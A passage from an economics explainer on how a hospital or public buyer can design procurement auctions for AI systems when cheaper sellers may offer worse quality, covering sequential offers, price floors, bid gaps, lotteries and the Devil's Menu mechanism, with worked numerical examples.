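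Under any incentive-compatible rule with payments no higher than necessary, the buyer's expected gain equals the average virtual surplus, *g*, of the sellers it buys from, counting zero when it buys nothing. The buyer therefore wants the seller with the highest *g*, but incentive compatibility prevents it from giving a seller with higher costs a better chance of being chosen than one with lower costs.

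If *g* falls as *q* rises, the cheapest seller is also the one the buyer most wants, so these two requirements agree. The best mechanism is then a second-price auction with a reserve price that excludes sellers whose *g* is negative. If *g* rises with *q*, the buyer most wants the costliest seller but can do no better than treat all sellers alike. It picks one at random and pays the highest reservation price any seller could have, provided that an average system is worth that much. Zhang derives both of Manelli and Vincent's results as special cases of a more general theorem. If *g* rises over some costs and falls over others, the buyer may do better with a floor price or a ban on certain ranges of bids.

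If reservation prices are spread evenly between 0 and 100, *F*/*f* equals *q*, so *g*(*q*) = *v*(*q*) − 2*q*. Price competition is then worth keeping if each extra dollar of cost adds less than two dollars of value.

Suppose there are two sellers and *v*(*q*) = 100 + *q*, so each extra dollar of cost adds one dollar of value. In the auction, on average, the winner's cost is 33.3, its system is worth 133.3, and the buyer pays 66.7 and gains 66.7. The buyer would gain only 50 on average by choosing a seller at random and paying 100. If instead *v*(*q*) = 3*q*, the winner's system is worth 100 on average and the buyer gains 33.3 from the auction. A randomly chosen system is worth 150 on average, so the buyer gains 50 after paying 100.

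A ministry may care about total benefit, including sellers' profits. Rents then matter less, because they only move money from the buyer to the sellers. If the ministry weighs both sides equally and the purchase does not leave it with a loss, it should drop price competition once an extra dollar of cost adds more than *one* dollar of value.

### Two sellers and three kinds of system

With sequential offers, the buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it price offer to one seller at a time until one accepts. The sellers don't need to guess what their rivals will do. Each accepts if the offer is at least its reservation price.

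Suppose there are two sellers, and each has one of three kinds of system:

- cheap, with a cost of 10 and worth 12 to the buyer (chance 0.3);
- good, with a cost of 40 and worth 100 (chance 0.4);
- overpriced, with a cost of 90 and worth 105 (chance 0.3).

The buyer offers 40 to one seller and, if that seller refuses, 40 to the other. Cheap and good sellers accept, so each offer has a 0.7 chance of success. The average value of an accepted system is (0.3 × 12 + 0.4 × 100) / 0.7 = 62.29, which leaves the buyer 22.29 after it pays 40. The first offer adds 0.7 × 22.29 = 15.6 to the buyer's average gain. The buyer makes the second offer only 30% of the time, so it adds 0.3 × 15.6 = 4.68, for a total of 20.28.

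A second-price auction with a reserve price of 40 excludes overpriced sellers too. But when a cheap seller faces a good one, the cheap seller always wins and is paid the good seller's bid of 40. The table compares the two procedures for each possible pair of sellers.

| The two sellers | Chance | Buyer's gain, auction | Buyer's gain, offers of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cheap | 0.09 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 − 40 = −28 |
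| One cheap, one good | 0.24 | 12 − 40 = −28 | −28 or 60, average 16 |
| One cheap, one overpriced | 0.18 | 12 − 40 = −28 | −28 |
| Both good | 0.16 | 100 − 40 = 60 | 60 |
| One good, one overpriced | 0.24 | 100 − 40 = 60 | 60 |
| Both overpriced | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each gain by its chance and adding the results gives 0.18 − 6.72 − 5.04 + 9.60 + 14.40 = 12.42 for the auction. For the offers, it gives −2.52 + 3.84 − 5.04 + 9.60 + 14.40 = 20.28, as before.

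The results differ in only two rows. If both sellers are cheap, the auction is better by 30, because competition brings the price down to 10. If one is cheap and the other good, which is much more common, the offers are better by 44 on average, because the buyer gets the good system half the time.

Part of the gap is an overpayment that arises because there are only three types. When a cheap seller beats a good one, the auction pays the cheap seller 40. If the cheap seller bid 40 itself, it would have only a half chance of gaining 30, so a payment of 25 would be enough to keep it from doing so. Cutting the payment to 25 raises the auction's average to 16.02, still well short of 20.28.

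No other rule based only on prices and chances of winning can beat the offers here. With separate types, the rent term is the gap to the next lower cost, multiplied by the share of cheaper sellers and divided by the type's own share. Subtracting this from the surplus gives a virtual surplus of 2 for a cheap system, 60 − 30 × 0.3/0.4 = 37.5 for a good one, and 15 − 50 × 0.7/0.3 ≈ −102 for an overpriced one. The buyer should therefore give cheap and good sellers the same chance of winning and never buy an overpriced system, as offers of 40 do.

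Inviting more bidders makes the auction worse for the buyer. The buyer's average gain falls to 7.04 with three sellers and becomes a loss of 0.30 with six, because it becomes more likely that at least one seller has low costs. With sequential offers, the buyer gains 21.68 on average with three sellers and 22.27 with six. Lopomo and colleagues make the more general point that when low-cost sellers tend to be low-quality, extra bidders in a standard auction can leave both the buyer and society worse off.

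### Setting the price and sticking to it

The buyer in the example knows the lowest price a good seller will accept. If it offered 39 instead, good sellers would refuse and only cheap ones would accept, so the buyer would lose 27 on every purchase and 13.77 on average. If it offered 41, its average gain would fall only slightly, to 19.37. A buyer who is unsure of that lowest price should therefore aim high, although purchasing departments usually try to aim low.

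The buyer must also refuse to make a better offer later. Once both sellers have turned down 40, the buyer knows that both are overpriced, and it could gain 15 by offering one of them 90. But a good seller earns nothing at 40, so it will refuse and wait if it sees any chance of being offered 90 later. Lopomo and colleagues assume that the buyer can commit to any rules it announces. A public body could come close by stating in the tender that the procurement ends if every seller refuses, although sellers might not believe officials who urgently need a system.

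The buyer also gains by naming the price. In *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026) analyse a case in which the seller proposes the price and only the seller knows whether an item's quality is 1 or 2. Buyers take a high price as a sign of high quality, so some sellers of low-quality items would like to charge it too. To deter them, the high price has to be about 1.96. Many sellers of high-quality items would rather ask for less and sell more often, but buyers would then doubt that their items were high quality. In the equilibrium they work out, a third of the possible gains from trade are lost. An offer from a buyer who doesn't know the item's quality carries no such signal, though it still loses any trade with a seller whose reservation price is higher.

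### Which seller to ask first

In the example, the sellers look alike, so the order of the offers does not matter. But a buyer often knows something that distinguishes the sellers, such as a past contract or a better test result. The buyer can then offer each seller a different price and estimate its own average gain if that seller accepts.

If the buyer has time to ask every seller, it should start with the one whose acceptance would bring the largest gain, however unlikely that seller is to accept. *Hiring Under Uncertainty* (2019) proves this for job offers by swapping two consecutive offers. Their order matters only if both would be accepted, and then the more valuable one should come first.

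Suppose a specialist medical company would bring an average gain of 30 and has a 50% chance of accepting, while a general supplier would bring 22 and has a 90% chance. Asking the specialist first gives an average gain of 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 22 = 24.9. Asking the general supplier first gives 0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 30 = 21.3.

If the buyer has time for only one offer, the chance of acceptance matters too. *Randomized Rounding Approaches to Online Allocation, Sequencing, and Matching* (2024) gives the rule of ranking sellers by the gain multiplied by the chance of acceptance. The general supplier is then the better choice, at 19.8 against 15. If there is time for several offers but not all, the buyer has to work out which sellers to include, then ask them in order of gain.

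The swap argument assumes fixed prices. But a buyer who still has other sellers to ask can offer the early ones less, and changing the prices could change the best order. *Sequential Offering in On-Demand Platforms* (2026) proves that a best-first order remains optimal if high costs are rarer than low ones and their frequency levels off as costs rise. The proof is about platforms that offer jobs to workers. Buying AI systems is more complicated, because a lower offer also changes which sellers accept, and therefore the average quality of what the buyer gets.

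### What an accepted offer reveals

When a seller accepts an offer of 40, the buyer learns only that the seller's reservation price is 40 or less. An overpriced seller would have refused, so the chance that the system is good rises from 40% to 57%, and the chance that it is cheap rises from 30% to 43%. The odds of good to cheap remain four to three.

The buyer learns more from a refusal than from an acceptance, because only an overpriced seller refuses, but by then the buyer has moved on from that seller. Asking the seller who accepted about its quality would not help, because both kinds of seller would answer "good". The offers protect the buyer's average result by pooling the two kinds of seller, without getting either to reveal which kind it is.

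The buyer is protected only on average. Accepted systems are worth 62.29 on average, but each is worth either 12 or 100, and the buyer loses 28 on 43% of purchases. The model assumes that the buyer cares only about its average gain, which is reasonable for a government that buys hundreds of systems. A hospital that buys one system and depends on it for years might prefer to buy nothing, or to spend part of the expected gain on checking quality.

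### Do better AI systems have higher reservation prices?

The case against auctions applies only if sellers of better systems have higher reservation prices. For AI, whether they do depends on what a seller would save, or could earn elsewhere, by not making the sale.

Money already spent on development, including safety tests run before release, doesn't count toward a seller's reservation price. A company that spent $100 million on training a model cannot get that money back by turning the hospital away. If a rival's model was trained for a tenth as much but costs the same to run, the two companies may have the same reservation price. Costs that the seller pays only if it wins do count. These include tests on the hospital's own records, adaptation to its software, staff to review doubtful letters, and monitoring after installation. If the hospital commissions a system that nobody has built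 yet, all of the development cost counts. The assumption therefore fits commissioned and heavily adapted systems better than off-the-shelf ones.

The cost of running a model also counts, and it probably rises with quality, because larger models and models that reason for longer or check their own work need more computing power for each answer. Reservation prices are private, so the nearest public evidence is list prices, which also include the seller's profit.

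That evidence is mixed. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured how much 20 models know and found that scores rose with the logarithm of price (correlation 0.78). There were exceptions, such as GPT-OSS-120B, which scored slightly higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 at about a thirtieth of the price. The link looks weaker for safety. *Lumen-bench* (2026) recorded how often 30 models that can use software tools took harmful actions. More expensive models did so less often, but the rank correlation was only −0.38.

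Other tests show how much a buyer can overpay. *GPBam* (2026) gave 29 models a German public-law exam. The cost of taking it varied by four orders of magnitude, while scores varied by a factor of 16. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) compared 13 set-ups of AI models, and only four offered the best performance available for their cost.

Sometimes the better system is cheaper because it is newer. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna came out eleven weeks after the company's flagship GPT-5.5 and cost a fifth as much per token. It did better on 9 of the 23 benchmarks reported for both, though it was much worse at recalling details from long documents. If most of the difference in cost between bidders comes from the age of their technology, *v*(*q*) may be flat or even fall with *q*, in which case an auction is the right choice.

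List prices can also hide differences in service. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) studied companies that host openly available models and found that many prices are close to the official price, while speed and capacity vary widely. A company with low costs and poor service can charge the same as everyone else, and buyers would discover the lower price it would accept only if they made it compete.

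A seller's other customers can strengthen the link between quality and reservation price. If the seller's computers are fully booked, serving the hospital means turning another customer away, so its reservation price includes what that customer would have paid. Companies with better systems probably have better-paying customers to turn away. A seller with idle capacity doesn't face this cost, unless other customers would hear of a low price and demand it too.

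What sellers plan to do after winning can also link low cost to low quality. Lopomo and colleagues give an example in which the winner decides how much effort to make and pays a fine for poor work. The most conscientious seller makes full effort at a total cost of 1. The least conscientious makes half the effort at a total cost of 0.75, including the expected fine, so it can bid lower. A company that plans to serve a compressed version of its model, or to skimp on monitoring, has the same advantage over an honest rival.

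A weak correlation between cost and quality doesn't by itself make an auction the better choice, because the choice depends on how much value an extra dollar of cost brings on average. Suppose systems costing one cent more per letter make, on average, one fewer serious mistake in every 1,000 letters, and each such mistake costs the hospital $500. The extra cent then brings 50 cents of value, far above the two-for-one threshold for evenly spread costs, even if many systems don't fit the pattern. If the hospital is wrong about the pattern, it overpays by about a cent per letter.

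If two bidders build on the same underlying model and pay the same price for it, newer technology can't explain why one bids lower. The lower bidder may be more efficient or willing to accept less profit, but it may also plan to spend less on adaptation, testing and review. The hospital cannot tell which from the bid alone.

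## Can a buyer keep some price competition without rewarding low quality?

In an open auction, the lowest bid wins, however low it is. With a fixed offer, sellers don't compete on price at all. Economists have designed auctions between these two, which let sellers compete only at prices where competition does the buyer little harm.

### A floor price and a lottery

Lopomo and colleagues designed the lowball lottery auction, a second-price auction with a floor. The buyer announces a floor price and a reserve price and allows only bids between the two. The lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. If several sellers bid the floor, the buyer draws lots among them and pays the winner the floor price.

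Suppose the floor is 75 and the reserve price is 100. Two sellers with costs of 10 and 50 both bid 75, and each has an even chance of selling at 75. If their costs are 10 and 90, the seller with a cost of 10 bids 75, wins, and receives 90. If their costs are 80 and 90, the floor makes no difference, and the seller with a cost of 80 wins and receives 90.

A seller needs to know only its own cost to bid well. It bids its cost if that lies between the floor and the reserve price, bids the floor if its cost is below the floor, and stays out if its cost is above the reserve price. As in any second-price auction, its bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid. The buyer can get the same result by announcing lower and lower prices until one seller remains or the price reaches the floor, and then drawing lots if several are left.

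This auction is the buyer's best choice when virtual surplus (the buyer's value from a seller minus its cost and information rent) first rises with cost and then falls. That happens when the main worry is the cheapest sellers, because the first dollars spent on quality matter a great deal and later ones matter less. Lopomo and colleagues give an example with two sellers whose costs are spread evenly. On a scale from 0 to 100, a system that costs *q* is worth

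*v*(*q*) = 4*q* − *q*²/50.

A system that costs 10 is worth 38, one that costs 50 is worth 150, and one that costs 100 is worth 200. The virtual surplus is *g*(*q*) = 2*q* − *q*²/50, where *q* is the system's cost. It rises from 0 at a cost of 0 to 50 at a cost of 50, then falls back to 0 at a cost of 100.

Raising the floor brings slightly costlier sellers into the lottery on equal terms with the cheaper ones. This helps the buyer as long as the newcomers have a higher virtual surplus than the average seller already in the lottery. The best floor is therefore the highest price *p* at which

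*g*(*p*) ≥ the average of *g* over all sellers with costs up to *p*.

In the example, both sides equal 37.5 when the floor is 75. With that floor, the buyer gains 36.8 on average, compared with 33.3 from either an ordinary auction or choosing at random and paying 100.

The best floor does not depend on how many sellers take part, but the benefit of using it does. With three sellers, the auction's average falls to 30.0, because the winner is likely to be cheaper and worse, while the lowball lottery's rises to 37.4. A ministry that counts sellers' profits as a benefit would usually set a higher floor. In this example, it would set the floor at 100 and choose a seller at random.

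### What a floor might have saved in Italy

Lopomo and colleagues estimated what a price floor would have been worth to Italian public buyers, who had awarded each contract to the lowest bidder at the price it bid. They used the economist Francesco Decarolis's estimate of how bidders' costs varied and his records of the winners' delays and cost overruns. Most contracts ran late, over budget, or both.

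The records covered only the winners, so they could not show whether the losing bidders would have done better. Lopomo and colleagues represented this unknown with a number between 0 and 1 for how closely quality follows cost. At 0, delays and overruns are unrelated to a bidder's cost, while at 1, a cheaper bidder always delivers later and overruns by more. For every value in between, they constructed a pattern in which the cheapest of seven bidders, the average number in these auctions, would produce the recorded delays and overruns. They then deducted €2,000 from a contract's value for each percentage point of delay or overrun.

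With the link at full strength, the best floor raised the buyer's surplus (the value of the work minus the payment) by 15% compared with the auction. At half strength the gain was about 2.5%, and with no link the buyer did best without a floor. According to Kellogg Insight, the government would have paid a little more at the start and saved more than that later through fewer delays and overruns.

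The study is more useful as a method for calculating a floor than as an estimate of what Italy lost. The gain depends almost entirely on how strong the link is, which the data do not show. The percentages also depend on the basic value of a finished contract, which the economists set high enough for every purchase to be worth making. With a higher value, the same saving in euros would have been a smaller percentage. The economists say they left out the robustness checks a policy recommendation would need.

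Other Italian evidence suggests that the link exists. Some buyers there used average-bid auctions, which favour the bid closest to the average and so work almost like a lottery. Decarolis found that delays and overruns tended to be lower in these auctions than when the lowest bid won. But *Can Lotteries Improve Procurement Outcomes?* (Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky, 2025) reports that production costs were a sixth higher in them. So Italian buyers seem to have got better work by giving up price competition, but at a considerable cost. A partial lottery could help in that situation.

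### Banning bids in the middle

A price floor helps when competition does the most harm at the lowest prices. For cases where the harm is elsewhere in the price range, Zhang analyzes a bid-restricted auction, in which sellers may bid only within certain ranges and the gaps between them exclude the most harmful prices. The lowball lottery auction is the special case with one allowed range and a gap below it.

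In one of Zhang's examples, which concerns reliability, each of two sellers has a cost equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A system that costs *q* is worth *v*(*q*) = 1/(1.33 − *q*) to the buyer.

To apply this to AI, suppose a hospital uses a system to draft discharge letters until its first dangerous failure, then withdraws it. Each year of use is worth $100,000, which is also the unit for costs. If a system fails at a constant rate of 1.33 − *q* times a year, the average time to its first failure is 1/(1.33 − *q*) years. The cheapest system lasts nine months on average and the most expensive about three years.

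Extra spending on quality helps most when a system is already good. An extra $10,000 adds about three weeks of use for the cheapest systems and more than eight months for the most expensive. The hospital's virtual surplus therefore falls from $75,000 for the cheapest seller to $17,000 for a seller whose cost is $62,000, then rises to $103,000 for the most expensive seller.

The hospital can't give higher-cost sellers a better chance of winning than lower-cost ones. So where virtual surplus rises with cost, the best it can do is give all sellers in that range the same chance. It then gets their average virtual surplus, so Zhang replaces the rising stretch with a flat one at that average, which economists call ironing. The flat stretch becomes a gap in the allowed bids.

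The gap has to start below $62,000. If it started there, the sellers inside it would have an average virtual surplus of about $40,000, but they would all lose to a seller just below the gap, whose virtual surplus is only $17,000. The hospital should extend the gap downwards until the seller at its lower edge has the same virtual surplus as the average seller inside it, which happens at $34,600, where both are about $32,400. Sellers may then bid anything up to $34,600, or exactly $100,000.

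Sellers whose costs fall in the gap round up to the next allowed bid. A seller with a cost of $50,000 can't bid that amount, and it would lose money if it bid $34,600 or less to beat a low-cost rival. So it bids $100,000 and hopes that its rival has done the same.

### Stopping sellers from jumping the gap

Rounding up creates ties, which give sellers a reason to undercut. If both sellers bid $100,000, the one with a cost of $50,000 has an even chance of making $50,000, or $25,000 on average. Under ordinary second-price rules, it could bid $34,600 instead, win for certain, and still receive its rival's bid of $100,000. That would double its expected profit, so many sellers with costs in the gap would bid below it.

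Zhang therefore lowers the payment when the winner has bid below a gap and the next-lowest bid is at its upper edge. If *L* and *H* are the lower and upper edges and *k* rivals have bid *H*, the winner receives

(*H* + *kL*) / (*k* + 1).

This payment makes a seller whose cost is exactly *L* indifferent between bidding *H* and bidding below the gap. If it bids *H*, it has one chance in *k* + 1 of earning *H* − *L*. If it bids below the gap, it wins for certain and earns the payment minus *L*, which equals its expected profit from bidding *H*.

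If one rival bids $100,000, the payment is (100,000 + 34,600)/2 = $67,300, or 0.673 in Zhang's units. The seller with a cost of $50,000 would now earn only $17,300 by undercutting, compared with $25,000 on average by bidding $100,000. A seller with a cost of $20,000 still prefers to bid low, because it earns $47,300 instead of $40,000 on average. But the hospital can't cut the payment much further. At $60,000, a seller with a cost of $30,000 would earn $30,000 by bidding low and $35,000 on average by bidding $100,000, so it would bid $100,000 and the hospital would lose a low bid.

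Under these rules the hospital gains $44,800 on average (0.448 in the original units), compared with $41,300 from a second-price auction and $39,400 from choosing at random and paying $100,000.

The bid-restricted auction does better than the ordinary auction only when both sellers' costs are above $34,600, which happens 43% of the time. Then the ordinary auction buys a system worth $137,200 on average for $78,200, while the bid-restricted auction buys one worth $167,100 for $100,000. The hospital pays $21,800 more and gets $29,900 more in value. If at least one seller's cost is $34,600 or less, both auctions choose the same winner and the hospital pays the same on average.

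### What the buyer must know

To set a floor or a gap, a buyer needs to know how costs are distributed among sellers and how much a system at each cost is worth. Lopomo and colleagues published software that finds the best floor from a spreadsheet, but filling in the values is hard. The user must enter the lowest and highest possible costs, how common each of ten costs in that range is, what a system at each of those ten costs is worth, and the number of bidders.

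Small errors in where the gap begins don't matter much. The hospital's average gain is $44,800 when the gap starts at $34,600. It would fall to $44,000 if the gap started at $20,000, and to $44,200 if it started at $50,000.

A mistake about where quality rises fastest is more expensive. If the hospital believed that the cheapest sellers were the problem and set a floor of $75,000, as in the Italian economists' two-seller example, it would gain only $35,800, less than from either the auction or a random choice. The hospital therefore needs to know where quality rises fastest, not just that better systems cost more.

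In the worst case, cost is unrelated to quality, and the gap makes the hospital pay $9,300 more per purchase for no benefit. If the pattern is real, the hospital gains $3,400. If these are the only two possibilities, the hospital should use the gap only if it is at least 73% sure the pattern is real. In the earlier example, the buyer gains 3.5 from the floor of 75 if the assumed link exists and loses 14.1 if it doesn't, so that buyer would have to be 80% sure of the link.

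Few buyers of AI can be that sure. The Italian estimates relied on bids from many auctions and records of what happened afterwards. A single hospital has neither, although a central purchasing agency could collect both. Even then, last year's bids may be a poor guide, because the cost of running a model can change a lot within months. Dangerous failures are also harder to count than delays in road building.

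A buyer that cannot estimate a floor could use the third-price lottery, a simpler rule described by Estache and colleagues. The buyer draws lots between the two lowest bidders and pays the winner the third-lowest bid. Sellers again do best by bidding their costs. With three sellers in the floor-price example, this rule would earn the buyer 35.0 on average, compared with 30.0 from the auction and 37.4 from the best floor. If cost and quality are unrelated, the lottery is still expensive, because it raises the average payment from 50 to 75.

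Both main designs also assume that the sellers look alike in advance. Lopomo and colleagues could not find a formula for sellers who differ, so they computed some examples. The best design still suppressed price competition when both sellers had low costs and allowed it when both had high costs. But instead of drawing lots between two low-cost sellers, the buyer always chose the same one, for instance the one whose quality depended less on its cost. A hospital choosing between an established medical company and a new reseller might therefore need a different price floor for each, which would be harder to justify to the reseller.

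### Can a public buyer defend refusing low bids and drawing lots?

An official who uses a price floor may pay 75 to a company that would have accepted 10. If a losing bidder then publicly offers to do the work for 40, the official has to refuse, because sellers who expected such offers to succeed would save their best price for later. Auditors and newspapers can see the higher price immediately but can't see the failures it prevented.

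Lopomo and colleagues point out that many public buyers already reject bids they consider abnormally low, and that the World Bank publishes guidance on doing so. Their auction instead lets cheap sellers compete, with the same chance of winning as anyone else who bids the floor. Some Japanese public auctions and some American auctions for medical equipment have also used floor prices.

These rules also let a buyer meet the demand for transparency that pushes governments towards the lowest bid. If the buyer publishes the floor, the reserve price and the method of drawing lots before anyone bids, officials have no room to favour a friend. This is a better defence against accusations of arbitrariness than against accusations of waste. To rebut a claim that it wasted money, the buyer needs evidence that cheap systems have served it badly.

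People resist lotteries because they dislike having their fate decided by chance, but some governments use them openly. Estache and colleagues describe how Uruguay and Ecuador award small public works contracts by lottery among companies that pass an initial screening. In Ecuador, political connections helped companies win contracts that officials awarded at their own discretion, but not those awarded by lottery.

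Bangladesh's experience was worse. Larger bidders set up several companies to improve their odds, and some inexperienced winners struggled to carry out the work. AI sellers could easily improve their odds in the same way by entering one model through several resellers. A buyer could respond by allowing only one entry in the draw for each underlying model, provided it can find out which model each bidder uses.

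To reduce resistance, Estache and colleagues suggest making the lottery less obvious. For example, an anonymous expert could rank the last two bidders, since studies of research grants have found that expert panels rank close proposals much as a lottery would. This seems a poor choice for a government, because the process would lose the openness that makes a lottery defensible and bidders could try to bribe the expert.

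Rules that follow the theory more closely may be harder to explain. Zhang considers a public buyer that wants the greatest total benefit, including sellers' profits, but must not lose money on average. In one example, sellers with high costs all submit the same top bid, and the buyer counts those bids only about 3% of the time, chosen at random after bidding closes. Few procurement officers would want to explain that rule to a losing bidder, and most could probably defend nothing more complex than a single floor price.

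Japan shows another problem with lotteries. Local governments there have traditionally set minimum prices at 80% to 90% of the most they will pay. When they announce the minimum in advance, bidders tend to bid exactly that amount, and a lottery decides the winner. Watanabe and Watanabe (2024) warn in *Investigation on Risk Perception of Public Owner* that awarding contracts this way may hold back the growth of honest companies that their communities trust.

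AI developers would face a similar incentive, because they decide how much to spend on serving each customer. In the floor-price example with two sellers, a seller with a cost of 50 expects a profit of 18.75, up from 12.5 in the ordinary auction. A seller with no costs expects 50 in both, so the floor reduces the advantage of having lower costs but doesn't remove it.

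## How can dividing sellers into groups make false claims unprofitable?

Floor prices and gaps in the allowed bids limit the damage from cheap, poor systems, but the buyer still can't tell which sellers have good ones. In *Lemons and Peaches*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2019) propose a mechanism called a Devil's Menu, which gets sellers to reveal this by making each seller's price depend on what the others claim. It requires many sellers and a way of dividing them into groups. The buyer must also know how many high-quality sellers each group contains, but not which sellers they are.

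If five sellers in a group say they have a good system and the buyer knows the group contains only four, it knows that at least one of them is lying. It cannot tell which, but it can buy from another group.

### The four stages

Each seller has one system, of either high or low quality. Sellers with high-quality systems all have the same reservation price, *V*, and sellers with low-quality systems have a reservation price of zero. The sellers are in *k* groups, and the buyer wants the high-quality systems from *q* of the groups.

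1. The buyer announces its prices and invites every seller to say "high" or "low".
2. Each seller sends one of the two messages or stays out, without knowing which price it will be offered.
3. The buyer divides the number of "high" claims in each group by the number of high-quality sellers it knows the group contains. It selects the *q* groups with the lowest ratios and draws lots to settle ties.
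4. Each seller learns its price and decides whether to sell. Sellers may walk away, but the buyer must buy from everyone who accepts.

There are four prices. The amount ε is very small, and θ lies between 2ε and *V* − ε. The numbers in brackets are for an example with *V* = 100, ε = 0.5 and θ = 21.

| | Seller said "high" | Seller said "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Group selected | *V* + ε (100.5) | θ (21) |
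| Group not selected | ε (0.5) | 2ε (1) |

Suppose there are five groups, each with four high-quality and six low-quality sellers, and the buyer selects one group. If everyone is honest, every group has a ratio of 4/4 = 1, so the buyer picks one at random. It pays 4 × 100.5 = 402 for the high-quality systems in that group and 6 × 21 = 126 for the low-quality ones. In the other four groups, the high-quality sellers refuse 0.5, and the 24 low-quality sellers accept 1 each. The buyer pays 552 in total. Without the menu, it could get the same four high-quality systems by offering 100.5 to everyone in one group, which would cost 1,005.

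### Why low-quality sellers tell the truth

When all the other sellers are honest, a low-quality seller that says "low" has a one-in-five chance of getting 21 and otherwise gets 1, so its expected payoff is 5.0. If it says "high" instead, its group's ratio rises to 5/4, the buyer selects another group, and the seller gets 0.5.

The buyer also has to prevent an outcome in which all the low-quality sellers say "high". The groups would again be tied, at a ratio of 10/4, and each liar would have a one-in-five chance of receiving 100.5 and would receive 0.5 otherwise, an average of 20.5. A seller that switched to "low" would give its group the lowest ratio, ensure that the buyer selected it, and receive 21. The buyer needs a θ this large because if it were 15, no liar would want to switch, and the lying could persist.

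Theorem 1 in *Lemons and Peaches* makes this general. If

θ ≥ (*q*/*k*)*V* + 2ε,

honesty by every seller is the only equilibrium, provided that no seller sends a message when another would never be worse for it and would sometimes be better. In the example, the right-hand side is 20 + 1 = 21.

The proof has three steps. First, high-quality sellers always say "high" because the prices for "low" are all below *V*, so no group's ratio can be less than 1. Second, no group can be certain of losing, because it would have to contain liars, and each liar would get at least 1 instead of 0.5 by saying "low". Third, the groups must therefore tie, and if they contained liars, each liar would expect at most (*q*/*k*)*V* + ε and would earn more by switching to "low" for θ. So the tie must be at a ratio of 1, where nobody lies.

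The menu is still subject to the limit that Manelli and Vincent found, under which a seller with a higher reservation price can't be more likely to sell. Low-quality sellers always sell here, while high-quality sellers sell one time in five. The gain comes from a smaller information rent, which is the profit the buyer must leave a low-quality seller to keep it honest. Without the counts, a low-quality seller could imitate a high-quality one and collect 100.5 one time in five, so the rent would have to be about 20 instead of the 5.0 needed with the counts.

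The buyer takes the 30 poor systems to deter high-quality sellers from saying "low". If the buyer instead paid a small fee and left the systems with their sellers, a high-quality seller would say "low" to collect a fee of 1, because it expects to gain only 0.1 by telling the truth (a one-in-five chance of 0.5).

The menu suits bulk purchases best. A hospital that wants only one system could draw lots among the four sellers who said "high" in the selected group. That would make lying less attractive, and θ could fall to 6. But the hospital would pay 100.5 for the good system and another 60 for 30 poor ones.

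### Buying from one group at a time

A buyer that wants several groups can run the menu repeatedly and select one group each time. Competition is weakest in the last round, when *k* − *q* + 1 groups remain, so Gersbach and colleagues show that the buyer needs

θ ≥ *V*/(*k* − *q* + 1) + 2ε.

Suppose the buyer in the example wants three of the five groups. If it selects them all at once, θ has to be 60 + 1 = 61, and the total cost is 2,316. If it selects them one at a time, three groups remain in the last round, so θ can fall to 34.3. The total cost is then about 1,836, assuming low-quality sellers in groups the buyer passes over keep their systems for the next round.

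This saves money only when *q* is strictly between 1 and *k*. The difference between *q*/*k* and 1/(*k* − *q* + 1) has the same sign as (*q* − 1)(*k* − *q*), which is zero when *q* = 1 or *q* = *k*. There is only one round anyway when the buyer buys one group, and the last group has no rival when the buyer buys all *k*.

Buying in rounds also makes the buyer harder to trust. After the first round, the buyer knows what every remaining seller said and would like to offer 100.5 to those who said "high" and nothing to the rest. Low-quality sellers who expect this will say "high" in the first round. Regulators face the same problem, which is called the ratchet effect.

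### Paying less for poor systems

In the example, 126 of the total of 552 goes to the six low-quality sellers in the selected group. The buyer could cut θ to 2ε, so that anyone who says "low" gets 1 whether or not the buyer selects their group. Honesty is still an equilibrium, because a seller who lies while the others are honest gets 0.5 instead of 1. The total falls to 402 + 30 = 432.

But it is no longer the only equilibrium. If every low-quality seller lies, each expects 20.5, and one that switches to reporting "low" gets 1. The sellers would much prefer this outcome, in which the buyer would pay 1,017 for four good systems.

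A six-price version removes the bad outcome by rewarding the first seller to stop lying. A seller that says "low" gets *V* − ε (99.5) if its group wins a place outright, but only 1 if the group wins by random draw or loses. The prices for saying "high" stay the same. If everyone were lying, a seller that switched to honesty would put its group in first place and get 99.5 instead of an expected 20.5. When everyone is honest, all the groups tie, so the buyer never pays the 99.5. The cost is again 432, and honesty is the only equilibrium.

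Gersbach and colleagues count a group as winning outright only if its ratio is strictly below the *q*th lowest. When the buyer selects one group, as in the example, no group can be below the lowest, so the seller that switched would get 1 and the lying could continue. Their proof does not cover this case. The buyer can fix the problem by paying 99.5 in any group that it selects without a draw.

The paper concedes that sellers may dislike the six-price version, because two sellers in selected groups can both report low quality and receive very different prices. A losing bidder would also find the rule hard to understand, since the highest price for admitting low quality exists only so that the buyer never has to pay it.

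### A threshold without groups

A buyer that knows how many sellers are high-quality (20 in the example) can use a simpler mechanism. If more than 20 sellers say "high", the buyer offers them nothing and offers 0.5 to everyone who said "low". If 20 or fewer say "high", the buyer picks four of them at random, pays each 100.5, and offers everyone else 0.5.

All 20 high-quality sellers say "high", so a single false claim raises the number of "high" claims to 21 and earns the seller who made it nothing. Low-quality sellers therefore tell the truth. The total cost is 402 + 15 = 417, slightly less than under the six-price menu.

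Gersbach and colleagues use this mechanism as a benchmark because it is so fragile. It can fail in three ways.

- **The buyer may have the wrong total.** If there are really 21 high-quality sellers, honest claims break the limit and the buyer gets no good systems at all. If there are 18, two low-quality sellers can lie safely, and a tenth of the systems bought at the high price will be poor on average.
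- **A seller may want the purchase to fail.** A company that would like the hospital to keep its current supplier could enter a poor system, say "high", and stop the whole purchase.
- **The buyer may try again after a failure.** A patient low-quality seller loses nothing by ruining the first round if it can collect the same 0.5 in the second. In the authors' two-round model, the buyer then gets its systems a round late.

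When sellers are divided into groups, one false claim affects only the liar's own group, and the buyer purchases from another. In the example, a saboteur removes ten sellers from consideration and leaves the buyer with four groups to choose from. According to the paper, the analysis extends to saboteurs in up to *k* − 1 − *q* groups, or three in the example.

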